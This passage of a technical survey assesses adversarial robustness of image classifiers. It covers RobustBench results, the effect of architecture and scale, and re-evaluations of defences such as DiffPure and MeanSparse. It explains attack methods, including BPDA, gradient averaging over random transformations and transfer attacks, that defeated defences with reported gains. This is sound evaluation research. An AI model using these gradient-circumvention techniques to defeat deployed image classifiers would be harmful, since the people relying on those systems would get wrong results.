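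The two figures overlap because the models with more data also tended to be larger. Some models with smaller but carefully selected training sets also beat others with far more data. For attacks that limit how much the pixels can change, Zimmerli and colleagues cite work on CIFAR-10 in which the robustness of adversarially trained networks grew with both network size and the number of synthetic training images. Robustness levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people. This is decent evidence that data helps adversarial training, but the size of the effect could be quite different on ImageNet.

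### A method whose gain is about one point

New training methods usually offer much less than these changes to the network. *Generalist++* is a typical and fairly careful example. It trains two copies of a network side by side, one on clean images with weights $\theta_1$ and one on adversarial images with weights $\theta_2$, and keeps a third set of weights $\theta_g$ as a running average:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_1+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_2\big)$$

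The mixing weight $\gamma$ sets how much the clean copy counts. After an initial period, both copies periodically restart from $\theta_g$, which keeps them from drifting apart. Only $\theta_g$ is kept after training, so the final network is no larger than usual. The method is meant to let each copy specialize while the average keeps most of what both have learned.

The ImageNet results at 4/255, with AutoAttack on 5,000 images, are:

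| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD training | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-50, *Generalist++* | 65.5% | 35.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, PGD training | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, *Generalist++* | 68.9% | 39.6% |

The method raises ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 1.5 points and its robust accuracy by 0.9 points. With 5,000 test images, each robust accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. The comparison is more precise than that because both networks were tested on the same images, and the gains are all positive, so the improvement may be real.

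It is less clear whether the method caused the gain. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of epochs, and if their baselines are the networks Salman and colleagues released, the baselines were not trained for the extra epochs. With a three-step training attack, each batch takes about four units of computation for the adversarial copy and one for the clean copy, so with twice as many epochs the total is about 2.5 times the baseline's. The running average could also account for part of the gain, since weight averaging is a common way to improve PGD training without any clean copy. A comparison with a baseline that has the same number of epochs and its own running average would resolve most of this uncertainty.

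Plain PGD training on the wider network beats *Generalist++* on ResNet-50 by 2.2 points of robust accuracy and 3 points of clean accuracy. It takes more computation, but if that computation is available, widening the network helps more than using *Generalist++*.

### Comparing on the same backbone

White-box robustness depends on adversarial training in all these experiments. In Shafahi and colleagues' test, a ResNet-50 had 0.04% accuracy at 2/255 without it and 43.4% with their method. Xie and Yuille took the convolutional filters of an adversarially trained ResNet-152 and refitted only the normalization layers on clean images, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they took filters from ordinary training and refitted the normalization layers on adversarial images, robust accuracy stayed at 0%. The filters themselves therefore have to be trained on adversarial images.

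Once a network is trained on adversarial images, the choice of architecture and training recipe can change the result by another 20 points or more. A new defence that uses a modern architecture gets those points whether or not the defence itself helps.

Plain PGD training on Swin-L gives 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. If a new defence applied to Swin-L scored 55%, it would beat the PGD-trained ResNet-50, at 35.0%, by 20 points, but it would probably have made the network about seven points less robust than plain PGD training would have.

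The baseline for such a defence therefore has to be adversarial training on the same backbone, with the same starting weights, data, image size, augmentation and number of epochs. For several modern architectures this doesn't require a new training run, because Singh and colleagues and the ARES project have released their weights. If the recipes differ, though, a released network is only a rough guide, and a claimed gain of one or two points needs a baseline trained with the same code. SiLU added 9.3 points on one network and 4.9 on another, and the convolutional stem added 4.1 on one and 0.9 on another, so a defence is also worth testing on more than one backbone.

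## Standard benchmarks: current levels, lost accuracy and attacks outside the trained budget

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, is the easiest place to find an adversarially trained baseline for ImageNet. The maintainers test every entry with the same attack and offer the weights of most for download, so the developer of a new defence can run published networks on the same images instead of training new ones.

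The ImageNet track allows $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 4/255. It tests models on 5,000 validation images with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which is given full access to the weights. With that many images, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about ±1.4 percentage points.

Accuracy measured on a smaller sample can be off by more than the gaps between the top networks on the leaderboard. The Swin-L network that scored 62.3% in the comparison by Reznik and colleagues scores 59.56% on the leaderboard. The weights are the same, but the comparison used 1,000 images and the leaderboard uses 5,000. The 1,000 images also seem slightly easier, since clean accuracy was 79.7% on them and 78.92% on the 5,000. A new defence that scored 61% on the 5,000 images would beat this Swin-L but look worse if compared with the 62.3%.

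### Which defences may enter

Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are in general not zero. A defence that rounds every pixel to one of a few values fails this, because tiny changes then have no effect on the output and PGD has no direction to follow.
- It gives the same output every time it sees the same image. This excludes random resizing and padding, which came second in the 2017 competition.
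- It doesn't run an optimization loop while classifying, for example to search for a cleaned-up version of each image.

They argue that defences which break these rules, except those with provable guarantees, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. For defences that follow the rules, they think a standard attack can estimate robustness accurately in most cases, which avoids the slow work of designing a new attack for every entry.

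A defence may be missing from the list because AutoAttack can't evaluate it fairly, so its absence is not evidence that it is weak. In that case, its developers have to show its strength with adaptive attacks. They can still use the listed networks as baselines, but a plain AutoAttack score for the defence wouldn't be comparable with the networks' scores.

### Two columns for robust accuracy

The restrictions don't guarantee that AutoAttack finds the worst changes, so Croce and colleagues also welcome results from other attacks. For each entry, the RobustBench leaderboard lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a separate column, the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy from any accepted test. Another column marks entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable.

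Ranking by AutoAttack accuracy instead of best known accuracy can change which network comes first. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an already trained network, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but a best known accuracy of 73.10%. The first-place network has 73.71% on both measures. AutoAttack alone would also have put MeanSparse first on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists it at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% after a stronger test.

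*VanillaBench* lists the MeanSparse version of Swin-L as the top ImageNet model, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. The model's best known accuracy is 58.92%, which puts it third. A paper that needs the current record should quote the best known figure, since the higher one is known to be wrong.

### Levels from 2019 to 2024

The following accuracies come from RobustBench's documentation, as stored in February 2026 by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Each row except the last shows the top entry of its period by best known accuracy. The 2019 network comes from the Robustness library, a software package by Engstrom and others. MIMIR is a training method that uses masked images.

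| Date | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50, Robustness library | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | Wide ResNet-50-2, Salman and colleagues | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12, light recipe | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| February 2023 | Swin-L, ARES | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| December 2023 | Swin-L, MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2024 | Swin-L, MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
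| None | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Robust accuracy doubled in less than four years and then levelled off. Since February 2023 the record has risen by 0.12 points, which is six images out of 5,000. The methods may have reached a limit, or people may have mostly stopped submitting. *VanillaBench* found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard still dated from 2024.

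The ensemble-trained networks of 2017 are not on the leaderboard, whose earliest ImageNet entry is from 2019. The rules don't exclude them, since they are deterministic networks with usable gradients, but they would probably rank near the bottom. Under iterated attacks they do about as badly as the single-step-trained Inception v3, which classified only 29.1% of images correctly at 2/255, half the leaderboard's budget. Anyone who wants to use an ensemble-trained network as a baseline at 4/255 has to run the test themselves.

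The leaderboard also corrects some figures that came from weaker attacks. Wong and colleagues reported 30.2% for their fast single-step method at 4/255, measured with 50-step PGD, but the leaderboard lists the same method at 26.24%. The leaderboard's figures for the ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2 of Salman and colleagues match those of the two PGD baselines in *Generalist++* after rounding, so those baselines are almost certainly the same networks.

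### The same network at 38% and 56%

Four of the entries that Ecosyste.ms lists use the same architecture, Swin-B, which is the smaller relative of Swin-L.

| Swin-B entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | 74.66% | 38.30% |
| ARES, 2023 | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| MIMIR, 2023 | 76.62% | 55.90% |
| From 2024 | 77.76% | 51.56% |

The difference of nearly 18 points between the first two rows must come from how the networks were trained, including their starting weights. The ARES network is better on both clean accuracy and robustness, so the difference isn't a trade of one for the other.

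Matching the architecture is therefore not enough to make a baseline fair. A new Swin-B defence with 50% robust accuracy would beat one adversarially trained Swin-B by almost 12 points but still be six points below what plain PGD training achieved in 2023. The three ResNet-50 entries vary less, from 26.24% to 34.96%.

### Would larger networks score higher?

In every family on the list, the larger network is more robust. The first row shows Singh and colleagues' networks, which have a convolutional stem.

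| Family | Tiny | Small | Medium or base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | 49.46% | 52.42% | 56.14% | 57.70% |
| XCiT | | 41.78% | 45.24% | 47.60% |
| ConvNeXt, ARES | | | 55.82% | 58.48% |
| Swin, ARES | | | 56.16% | 59.56% |

The last increase in model size adds between 1.6 and 3.4 points. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L each have just under 200 million parameters, which is not large for an image model today. The only bigger entry is MixedNUTS, which combines a ConvNeXt and a Swin-L and mostly improves clean accuracy (81.48%, the highest on the track).

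So there is good reason to expect that a larger network would pass 60% under the same test. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) likewise takes the results for Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, together with a CIFAR-10 record that used 50 million additional images, as signs that bigger models and more data would further improve adversarial training, but the obstacle is the computation required.

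The leaderboard's first place is therefore a good baseline for networks of about that size, but it doesn't mark the limit of adversarial training.

### What robustness costs on unaltered images

*VanillaBench* calculates the clean accuracy that each RobustBench entry has given up as a simple difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}=a_{\text{robust}}-a_{\text{reference}}$$

Here $a_{\text{robust}}$ is the clean accuracy of the robust network and $a_{\text{reference}}$ is that of a network without adversarial training. The result depends heavily on which reference one chooses. For the ImageNet track, the averages over 30 models are:

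| Reference | Its clean accuracy | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of any kind | 91.00% | −17.88 points |
| Median published model | 82.60% | −9.48 points |
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 83.12% (median) | −8.52 points |

The same-architecture comparison in the last row is the most useful because it mostly isolates the accuracy lost by making a network robust. The 17.88-point gap to CoCa, the best model of any kind, also includes accuracy lost by using a weaker model, since CoCa differs from the robust networks in much more than the absence of adversarial training.

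*VanillaBench* gives the 30 models a mean clean accuracy of 73.12% and a mean robust accuracy of 46.69%. One of the 30 seems to be the undefended ResNet-50 that the leaderboard lists for comparison. The track has only 29 robust entries, with a mean clean accuracy of 73.01%, and adding the undefended network raises the mean to 73.12%. This would also explain why *VanillaBench* reports one ImageNet model that beats its own ordinarily trained version, by 0.39 points. The ordinary ResNet-50 in its comparison must have a clean accuracy of 76.13%, because the network of Wong and colleagues has a reported loss of 20.51 points relative to it. The leaderboard's undefended ResNet-50 has 76.52%, which is 0.39 points higher.

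Without this network, mean robust accuracy rises to about 48.3% and the average loss of clean accuracy to about 8.8 points. The correction is small, but it removes the only apparent case of adversarial training without a loss of clean accuracy.

(Two other details in the paper need care. It credits the smallest gap to the median model, 1.02 points, to a ConvNeXt-B, but the arithmetic fits only MixedNUTS. And its figure captions give an ImageNet reference of 93.58%, which is higher than the best model in its own tables.)

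The 8.8-point loss is an estimate, because *VanillaBench* takes the ordinary accuracies from published sources and did not retrain any networks. Where a robust network has a modified stem, it uses the closest standard design. For older architectures it uses the original weights instead of newer ones trained with a better recipe, which makes the loss look smaller than it would against the best ordinary training. An independent check exists for one network. Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with and without adversarial training and found a loss of 11.9 points at 4/255, and the *VanillaBench* method gives 12.1 for the same network.

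The accuracy loss also varies a lot with the task. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255, it averages 17.47 points compared with the same or a similar architecture, about twice the loss on ImageNet.

### When the trade is worth making

Whether a loss of this size is acceptable depends on how often someone attacks. *VanillaBench* declines to merge clean and robust accuracy into a single number, with the good reason that any such number hides information. But a user who knows roughly how common attacks are can still work out which network makes fewer errors. Let $q$ be the share of images that an attacker has altered, $c$ the loss of clean accuracy and $r$ the robust accuracy. If the undefended network gets every attacked image wrong, the two networks are equally accurate when

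$$(1-q)\,c=q\,r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{c}{c+r}$$

For the ResNet-50 with ordinary training and the one trained with the method of Salman and colleagues, $c$ is 12.5 points and $r$ is 35.0, so the break-even share is 26%. With the corrected averages for the whole track, it is about 15%. If the share of adversarial images is below break-even, the undefended network makes fewer mistakes overall.

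This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is rarely true where security matters. An attacker can choose the images and sometimes the wrong labels too, so one attacked image may do more harm than many accidental errors. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the attacker has the weights and is willing to run AutoAttack. An undefended network would keep some of its accuracy against weaker attackers.

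### What a score at 4/255 covers

A robust accuracy of 59.68% at 4/255 applies to images in which no pixel value differs by more than four levels from a photograph in the sample. Accuracy is at least as high for smaller budgets and against attackers without the weights, although a defence built only for transfer attacks, such as PubDef, can do far better against those attacks.

A network's score at 4/255 is only an upper bound on its score at larger budgets, where the networks can rank differently. A claim such as "more robust than Swin-L" therefore needs to specify "at 4/255".

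Other ways of measuring the change raise a different problem. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of their absolute values. Both limit the total change instead of the largest one. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 2. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The attacker can spread the change evenly, which moves each value by

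$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.0052$$

or about 1.3 levels. This is well inside what an $\ell_\infty$-trained network has learned to withstand. But the attacker can also spend everything on four values and turn each of them from fully dark to fully bright, a change 64 times larger than any the network saw in training. The reverse holds too. Moving every value by four levels gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 6.1, three times this attacker's budget. Neither set of changes contains the other, so robustness under one norm can't prove robustness under the other.

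Some robustness carries over to attacks not used in training, and the amount depends on the architecture. Singh and colleagues found that a convolutional stem made $\ell_\infty$-trained networks more robust to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. Two networks with equal scores at 4/255 can therefore differ in their robustness to these attacks. The leaderboard doesn't measure this difference, because its only $\ell_2$ track is for CIFAR-10 and it has no $\ell_1$ track.

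### Fog, blur and other corruptions

Most corrupted images were not altered by an attacker. RobustBench has separate tracks for common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and results on these tracks show that one kind of robustness poorly predicts another.

In one example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest of five levels of fog. Three adversarially trained networks correctly classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. An attacker's changes are small and detailed, while fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, so training against attacks needn't prepare a network for fog. Croce and colleagues cite work that explains the effect by the spatial frequencies each corruption disturbs.

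Fog is an unfavourable case, and they note that adversarial training helps on average over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions. The table that Ecosyste.ms stores supports this. An ordinary network has 73.46% accuracy there, and three networks from the $\ell_\infty$ track have 76.78%, 80.12% and 82.82%. But the top entry has 92.78%, and AugMix, a popular method that only mixes simple image distortions into training, reaches about 89%. Adversarial training is therefore an indirect way to make a network handle bad weather and poor cameras.

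The norm used in training matters here too. A network with the same architecture as one of those three, but trained against $\ell_2$ changes, scored 88.23% on the corrupted images, compared with 82.82% for the $\ell_\infty$ version.

ImageNet has two sets of corruptions. ImageNet-C applies familiar corruptions to the 2D image, while ImageNet-3DCC accounts for the geometry of the scene, so fog hides distant objects first. Croce and colleagues added the second set in 2022, partly because networks may have overfitted to the first. None of the top four entries for ImageNet corruptions appears on the $\ell_\infty$ list. The best of them, a vision transformer, has 67.55% accuracy on corrupted images and 81.38% on clean ones.

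Even this simpler kind of test is sensitive to details. Until May 2022, the evaluation enlarged the ImageNet-C images and cropped them again, although they were already the right size. Removing that step swapped the first two places.

### Visible changes without a size limit

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 image models and set no limit on changes to the images, provided that a person could still recognize the object. They used six groups of attacks: random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture, pasted objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and artistic versions of the ImageNet classes, such as drawings. These are attacks only in a loose sense, because none is optimized to fool a particular model.

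The drop of about three points in attack success for ten times more training data shrinks once model size enters the calculation. The two factors had a correlation of 0.59, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted them together:

$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

ASR is the attack success rate in percent. In this formula, ten times as many images now lower it by half a point, and ten times as many parameters lower it by 12.5 points. The best model, DINOv2-G, has 1.14 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million selected images. The formula predicts an attack success rate of about 20% for it, but the actual rate was 10.3%. Size alone evidently doesn't explain its robustness, and Zimmerli and colleagues point to the careful selection of its data.

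We can't infer from these results how the leaderboard's networks would do, because none of the 36 models had $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training. A low error rate under masks and drawings is also no evidence that DINOv2-G would resist AutoAttack, and the study included no gradient attacks.

One of their experiments bears on adversarial training in general. They trained three ResNet-50 networks for three more epochs, with a geometric mask on half of the images. The networks then coped with masks of other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not with masks in colours they hadn't seen. Training against one family of changes also protected the networks against some changes outside the training examples, but nobody had chosen which ones.

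People had much less trouble. Six participants sorted masked pictures into ten classes and were right more than 93% of the time, even with the densest mask. At that density, the best models still failed on about 13% of the images that people recognized.

### Do robust networks see categories as people do?

A common argument for adversarial training is that a network which ignores imperceptible changes must rely on the same features as people. Reznik and colleagues tested a strong version of this idea, that robust networks also place category boundaries where people do.

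They took the four networks from the architecture comparison and looked for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. For networks $f$ and $g$ and two different classes $A$ and $B$, they minimized

$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log g(B\mid x)$$

This quantity is small only if $f$ classifies the image $x$ with high confidence as, say, a lion, while $g$ classifies it with equal confidence as a race car. An evolutionary search adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of altering pixels directly, so the resulting pictures contain object-like shapes rather than noise. Because the search uses no gradients, gradient masking can't interfere with it.

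The experiment used six pairs of networks and eight classes, with three images for each combination of network pair and classes, for a total of 1,008 pictures. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture by choosing between the two candidate classes.

The four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make them disagree, which is no better than chance. The majority answer among the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' agreement with people stayed near 50% even for pictures on which all ten people gave the same answer.

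Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks give opposite answers on every picture, so a person's choice always agrees with exactly one of them. The average over both networks therefore has to be 50%, and the four reported figures do average 50.0%. The experiment could have revealed a network that people consistently agree with, but it didn't. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues shows that if one of the four had matched human judgement, it would have scored about 86% and the others would have scored lower.

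Networks that weren't used to make a picture provide better evidence, because the way it was made doesn't push their agreement towards 50%. The four networks reached 64.6% to 72.0% agreement on pictures designed to make the others disagree. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 networks from RobustBench. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0 points.

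The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the networks. The search was for pictures that confuse robust networks, and other robust networks probably share some of those weaknesses, but nobody did a similar search for pictures that people disagree about. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people may have similar blind spots that are hard to find, because an experimenter can't show one person thousands of trial images.

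The comparison also had no undefended network, so the study can't show whether adversarial training brings networks closer to human judgement or further from it. Earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Reznik and colleagues cite, suggests that it brings them closer, because people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network when it and an ordinary one disagreed.

Among the 17 additional networks, those with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people significantly more often. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but these data do not support the claim that raising accuracy by another two points at 4/255 makes a network more human-like.

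## Re-evaluations: new defences compared with adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training changes the images a network learns from but not its design, so it is easy to combine with other methods. Many newer defences are additions to a network, either a step that alters the image before it reaches the network or a layer inserted into an already trained network. Their developers usually claim that the addition beats an adversarially trained network or improves one. In several well-known cases, a stronger attack removed the gain, and in some the combination was weaker under that attack than the network without the addition.

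### Altering the image before classification

Guo, Rana, Cissé and van der Maaten (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, proposed compressing an image, reducing its number of colour levels or rebuilding it from patches of clean photographs before classifying it. Their baseline, an ensemble-trained network, did better than the transformations against FGSM, the type of attack closest to its training, and worse against the other attacks. But their attacker knew the network and not the transformation applied before it.

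The random resizing and padding defence, which came second in the 2017 competition, works in a similar way. Its developers recommended putting it in front of the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked both defences with full knowledge of the added step. Such an attacker faces two obstacles. The first is that many transformations have no useful gradient. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32, pixels at 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient there is zero. Yet raising the pixel to 113 turns it into 128, which may well change the network's answer.

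The attack therefore uses the real transformation $g$ to compute the network's answer, but ignores it when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L(\theta,g(x),y)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L(\theta,z,y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. It works here because a transformed image has to stay close to the original, or the network couldn't classify it. (If it didn't stay close, the attacker would need a better stand-in than the identity.)

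The other obstacle is randomness. A change computed for one random size and position may fail for the next. The attacker can deal with this by averaging the gradient over $k$ random versions $t_1,\dots,t_k$ of the transformation:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta,t_j(x),y)$$

With these two techniques, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of both defences to zero. They tested the added steps alone, in front of networks without adversarial training. The steps therefore provide no robustness of their own against an informed attacker, but the test did not cover the combination with adversarial training that the developers of random resizing recommended. There is little reason to expect much from that combination, since an ensemble-trained network by itself had only 1.3% accuracy under the white-box attacks of Kannan and colleagues.

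### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

DiffPure is a much more powerful version of the same idea. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie and colleagues (2022) add enough random noise to the image to mask the attacker's change. They then recover a clean image for an ordinary classifier using a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise step by step. They reported higher accuracy under AutoAttack than adversarially trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

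DiffPure removes noise in many steps, and storing them to compute an exact gradient takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used a method that avoids storing them. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, argued that this gave the attacker a poor gradient. They attacked a version with fewer steps, which let them compute the gradient directly, and averaged the gradient over many random draws. PGD with this gradient was a stronger attack than AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to well below that of comparable adversarially trained networks.

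AutoAttack was the wrong test for DiffPure, which uses randomness and runs a loop while classifying. The leaderboard's rules would exclude it for either reason.

DiffPure also needs far more computation per image than a single adversarially trained network, so the network would still have an advantage if the two had equal robust accuracy.

### MeanSparse, a layer added after training

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) makes a more modest claim, which needs a more careful test. The method takes an adversarially trained network, freezes its weights and inserts a simple operation before each activation function.

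Amini and colleagues reason that adversarial training weakens a network's response to fragile patterns in images without removing it. They expect the remaining response to appear as small variations around a feature's average value. Values near the average are the most common, so they carry the least information. Erasing small differences there should therefore do the classifier little harm while removing something useful to the attacker.

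For each channel (one type of internal feature), they compute the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training set. The added layer then changes an incoming value $a$ to

$$a'=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.50, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The threshold is then 0.15, so the layer turns every value between 0.05 and 0.35 into 0.20. If an attacker shifts a value from 0.10 to 0.30, the layer still outputs 0.20.

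The whole network uses the same $\alpha$. Gradient descent can't find it, so Amini and colleagues try several values and look for the one that gives the most robustness while leaving clean accuracy nearly unchanged. Changing $\alpha$ affects two adversarially trained ImageNet networks quite differently. The robustness figures below are for APGD-CE, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

| $\alpha$ | ConvNeXt-L, clean | ConvNeXt-L, robust | RaWideResNet, clean | RaWideResNet, robust |
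|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added layer | 78.02% | 60.28% | 73.58% | 52.24% |
| 0.25 | 77.94% | 61.12% | 72.82% | 53.92% |
| 0.35 | 77.74% | 61.54% | 71.74% | 52.92% |
| 0.50 | 76.90% | 62.32% | 61.78% | 43.06% |

ConvNeXt-L keeps gaining robustness up to the largest $\alpha$ tried. RaWideResNet, a modified wide ResNet, gains robustness at first and then loses nearly 12 points of clean accuracy. The ImageNet figures come from test images only, so choosing $\alpha$ from them could overstate the result. The bias is probably small, because accuracy changes smoothly with $\alpha$ and the CIFAR-10 training images show a similar pattern.

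The paper's main ImageNet result is 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, with the added layer on Swin-L. Its first version claimed a much narrower record of 59.64%, against 59.56% for the previous leader, Swin-L without the layer. Most of the difference between the two claims comes from the choice of network. The 59.64% is probably for ConvNeXt-L, which has 58.48% on the leaderboard without the layer. If so, the 0.08-point lead in the first version came from comparing two different backbones, and the layer's effect was a gain of 1.16 points.

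A gain of 2.56 points on Swin-L would have been well worth the small amount of extra computation. The layer needs no training, only one pass over the training images to collect the averages, which took 89 minutes for ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet. The layer lengthened the APGD-CE test by about 3%.

### An adaptive attack that was too weak

Inside the band around the mean, the added layer is flat, so its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks the gradient and could explain the gain under white-box attacks. They offer two pieces of evidence that the gain is real, both from a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

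Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the layer with $\alpha=0.2$ raised accuracy from the unmodified network's 57.37% to 60.30%. This shows that the gain doesn't depend entirely on misleading gradients, but Square Attack is weak here. APGD cut the unmodified network's accuracy to 49.12%, so on at least 8% of all images, Square Attack failed where a stronger attack could succeed. The flat band may also hinder Square Attack's random search, because a change that stays inside the band doesn't affect the scores that guide the search.

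The other is an adaptive attack that knows where the added layers are. It maximizes

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\sum_i\big\|m_i\odot(z_i-z_i^{\delta})\big\|_p^q$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i^{\delta}$ are the inputs to the $i$-th added layer for the original and altered images. The mask $m_i$ is 1 where the layer flattens the original value and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. The second term penalizes changes that the layer would erase, which steers the attack towards features that still pass through the layer.

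| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50-step PGD | Adaptive attack | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | 51.56% | 51.56% | 49.12% |
| $\alpha=0.20$ | 53.89% | 53.56% | 50.37% |
| $\alpha=0.35$ | 55.50% | 55.26% | 51.36% |

(The adaptive column shows the lower result of two variants, and the APGD column uses both of AutoAttack's losses.)

The adaptive attack lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points more than the PGD attack on which it was built, and Amini and colleagues conclude that most of the gain survives. But the standard attack in the last column lowered accuracy by over three points more than the adaptive one, even though nobody had adapted it to the layer.

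The design of the penalty probably explains part of this. It discourages the attacker from changing the flattened features, and it doesn't restore the missing gradient. But an attacker can exploit those features, because although the layer erases small changes within the band, it magnifies changes that cross the band's edge. In the example above, a value of 0.34 becomes 0.20 and a value of 0.36 stays at 0.36, so raising the value by 0.02 changes the layer's output by 0.16, eight times as much.

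### After the attack got a usable gradient

BPDA suits this layer well. It runs the network with the layer in place but computes the gradient as if the layer let every value through. RobustBench lists the results of APGD with this change for two CIFAR-10 networks and one CIFAR-100 network. For ImageNet, the figure is RobustBench's best known accuracy for the modified Swin-L.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
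|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The layer improves the result in every row under AutoAttack, but under the strongest known attack the modified networks all score between 0.4 and 2.1 points lower than the original networks.

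The comparison is slightly uneven because the modified networks faced a further attack as well as AutoAttack. An extra attack nearly always causes a few more images to be misclassified, so the losses of about half a point may overstate the harm. The 2.13-point loss on RaWideResNet is harder to explain this way. The cautious reading is that the layer has no confirmed robustness benefit and may reduce robustness. The paper's current version still presents the AutoAttack figures as record results.

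The MeanSparse networks satisfy the leaderboard's rules, and the leaderboard doesn't show its warning about unreliable AutoAttack results for any of the three CIFAR entries. This is mild evidence against Croce and colleagues' view that a standard attack is accurate enough for such defences. An error of two or three points is small when testing whether a defence works at all, but it is larger than the gaps that decide first place.

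The maintainers of RobustBench worry about "overadaptation" of new defences to AutoAttack, which can happen without any developer intending it. If people try many small changes and publish those that raise the AutoAttack score, some of the published changes will have raised it by hindering AutoAttack rather than by making the network more robust.

### The cheapest adaptive attack

A 2021 defence illustrates a test that needs almost no skill. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* adds a block to an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. The block treats the network's features as a system that evolves over time. Training encourages nearby starting points to settle at the same place, so the effect of a small change to the image should fade.

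The original network has 66.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the block raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 71.28%. However, AutoAttack combined with adversarial examples computed on the original network lowered the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, 2.4 points below the original's.

Such a test costs very little, because anyone who has attacked the baseline already has the images. If the addition really protects the network, most of those images should stop working. If they work better than attacks computed on the full defence, the addition is hiding the gradient. (The leaderboard's warning did appear for this entry, so AutoAttack can sometimes detect the problem even when it can't break the defence.)

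Adding a defence to an adversarially trained network can also undermine the adversarial training. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* replaces the activation function with one that keeps only the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are largest, so the network's output can change abruptly and its gradient is an unreliable guide for attacks. On the leaderboard, one such network has 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Running Square Attack 30 times, plus one more run of APGD-CE, reduced this to 7.40%.

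RobustBench also cites an adaptive test that reduced the accuracy of a different network with this activation function, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, to 0.16%. Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18, with ordinary ReLU and PGD training, had 47.77% accuracy under APGD at practically the same budget. The training recipes differ, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 47 points. A plausible reason is that the training attack followed the same poor gradient as the test attacks, and so never found the images that the network needed to learn from.

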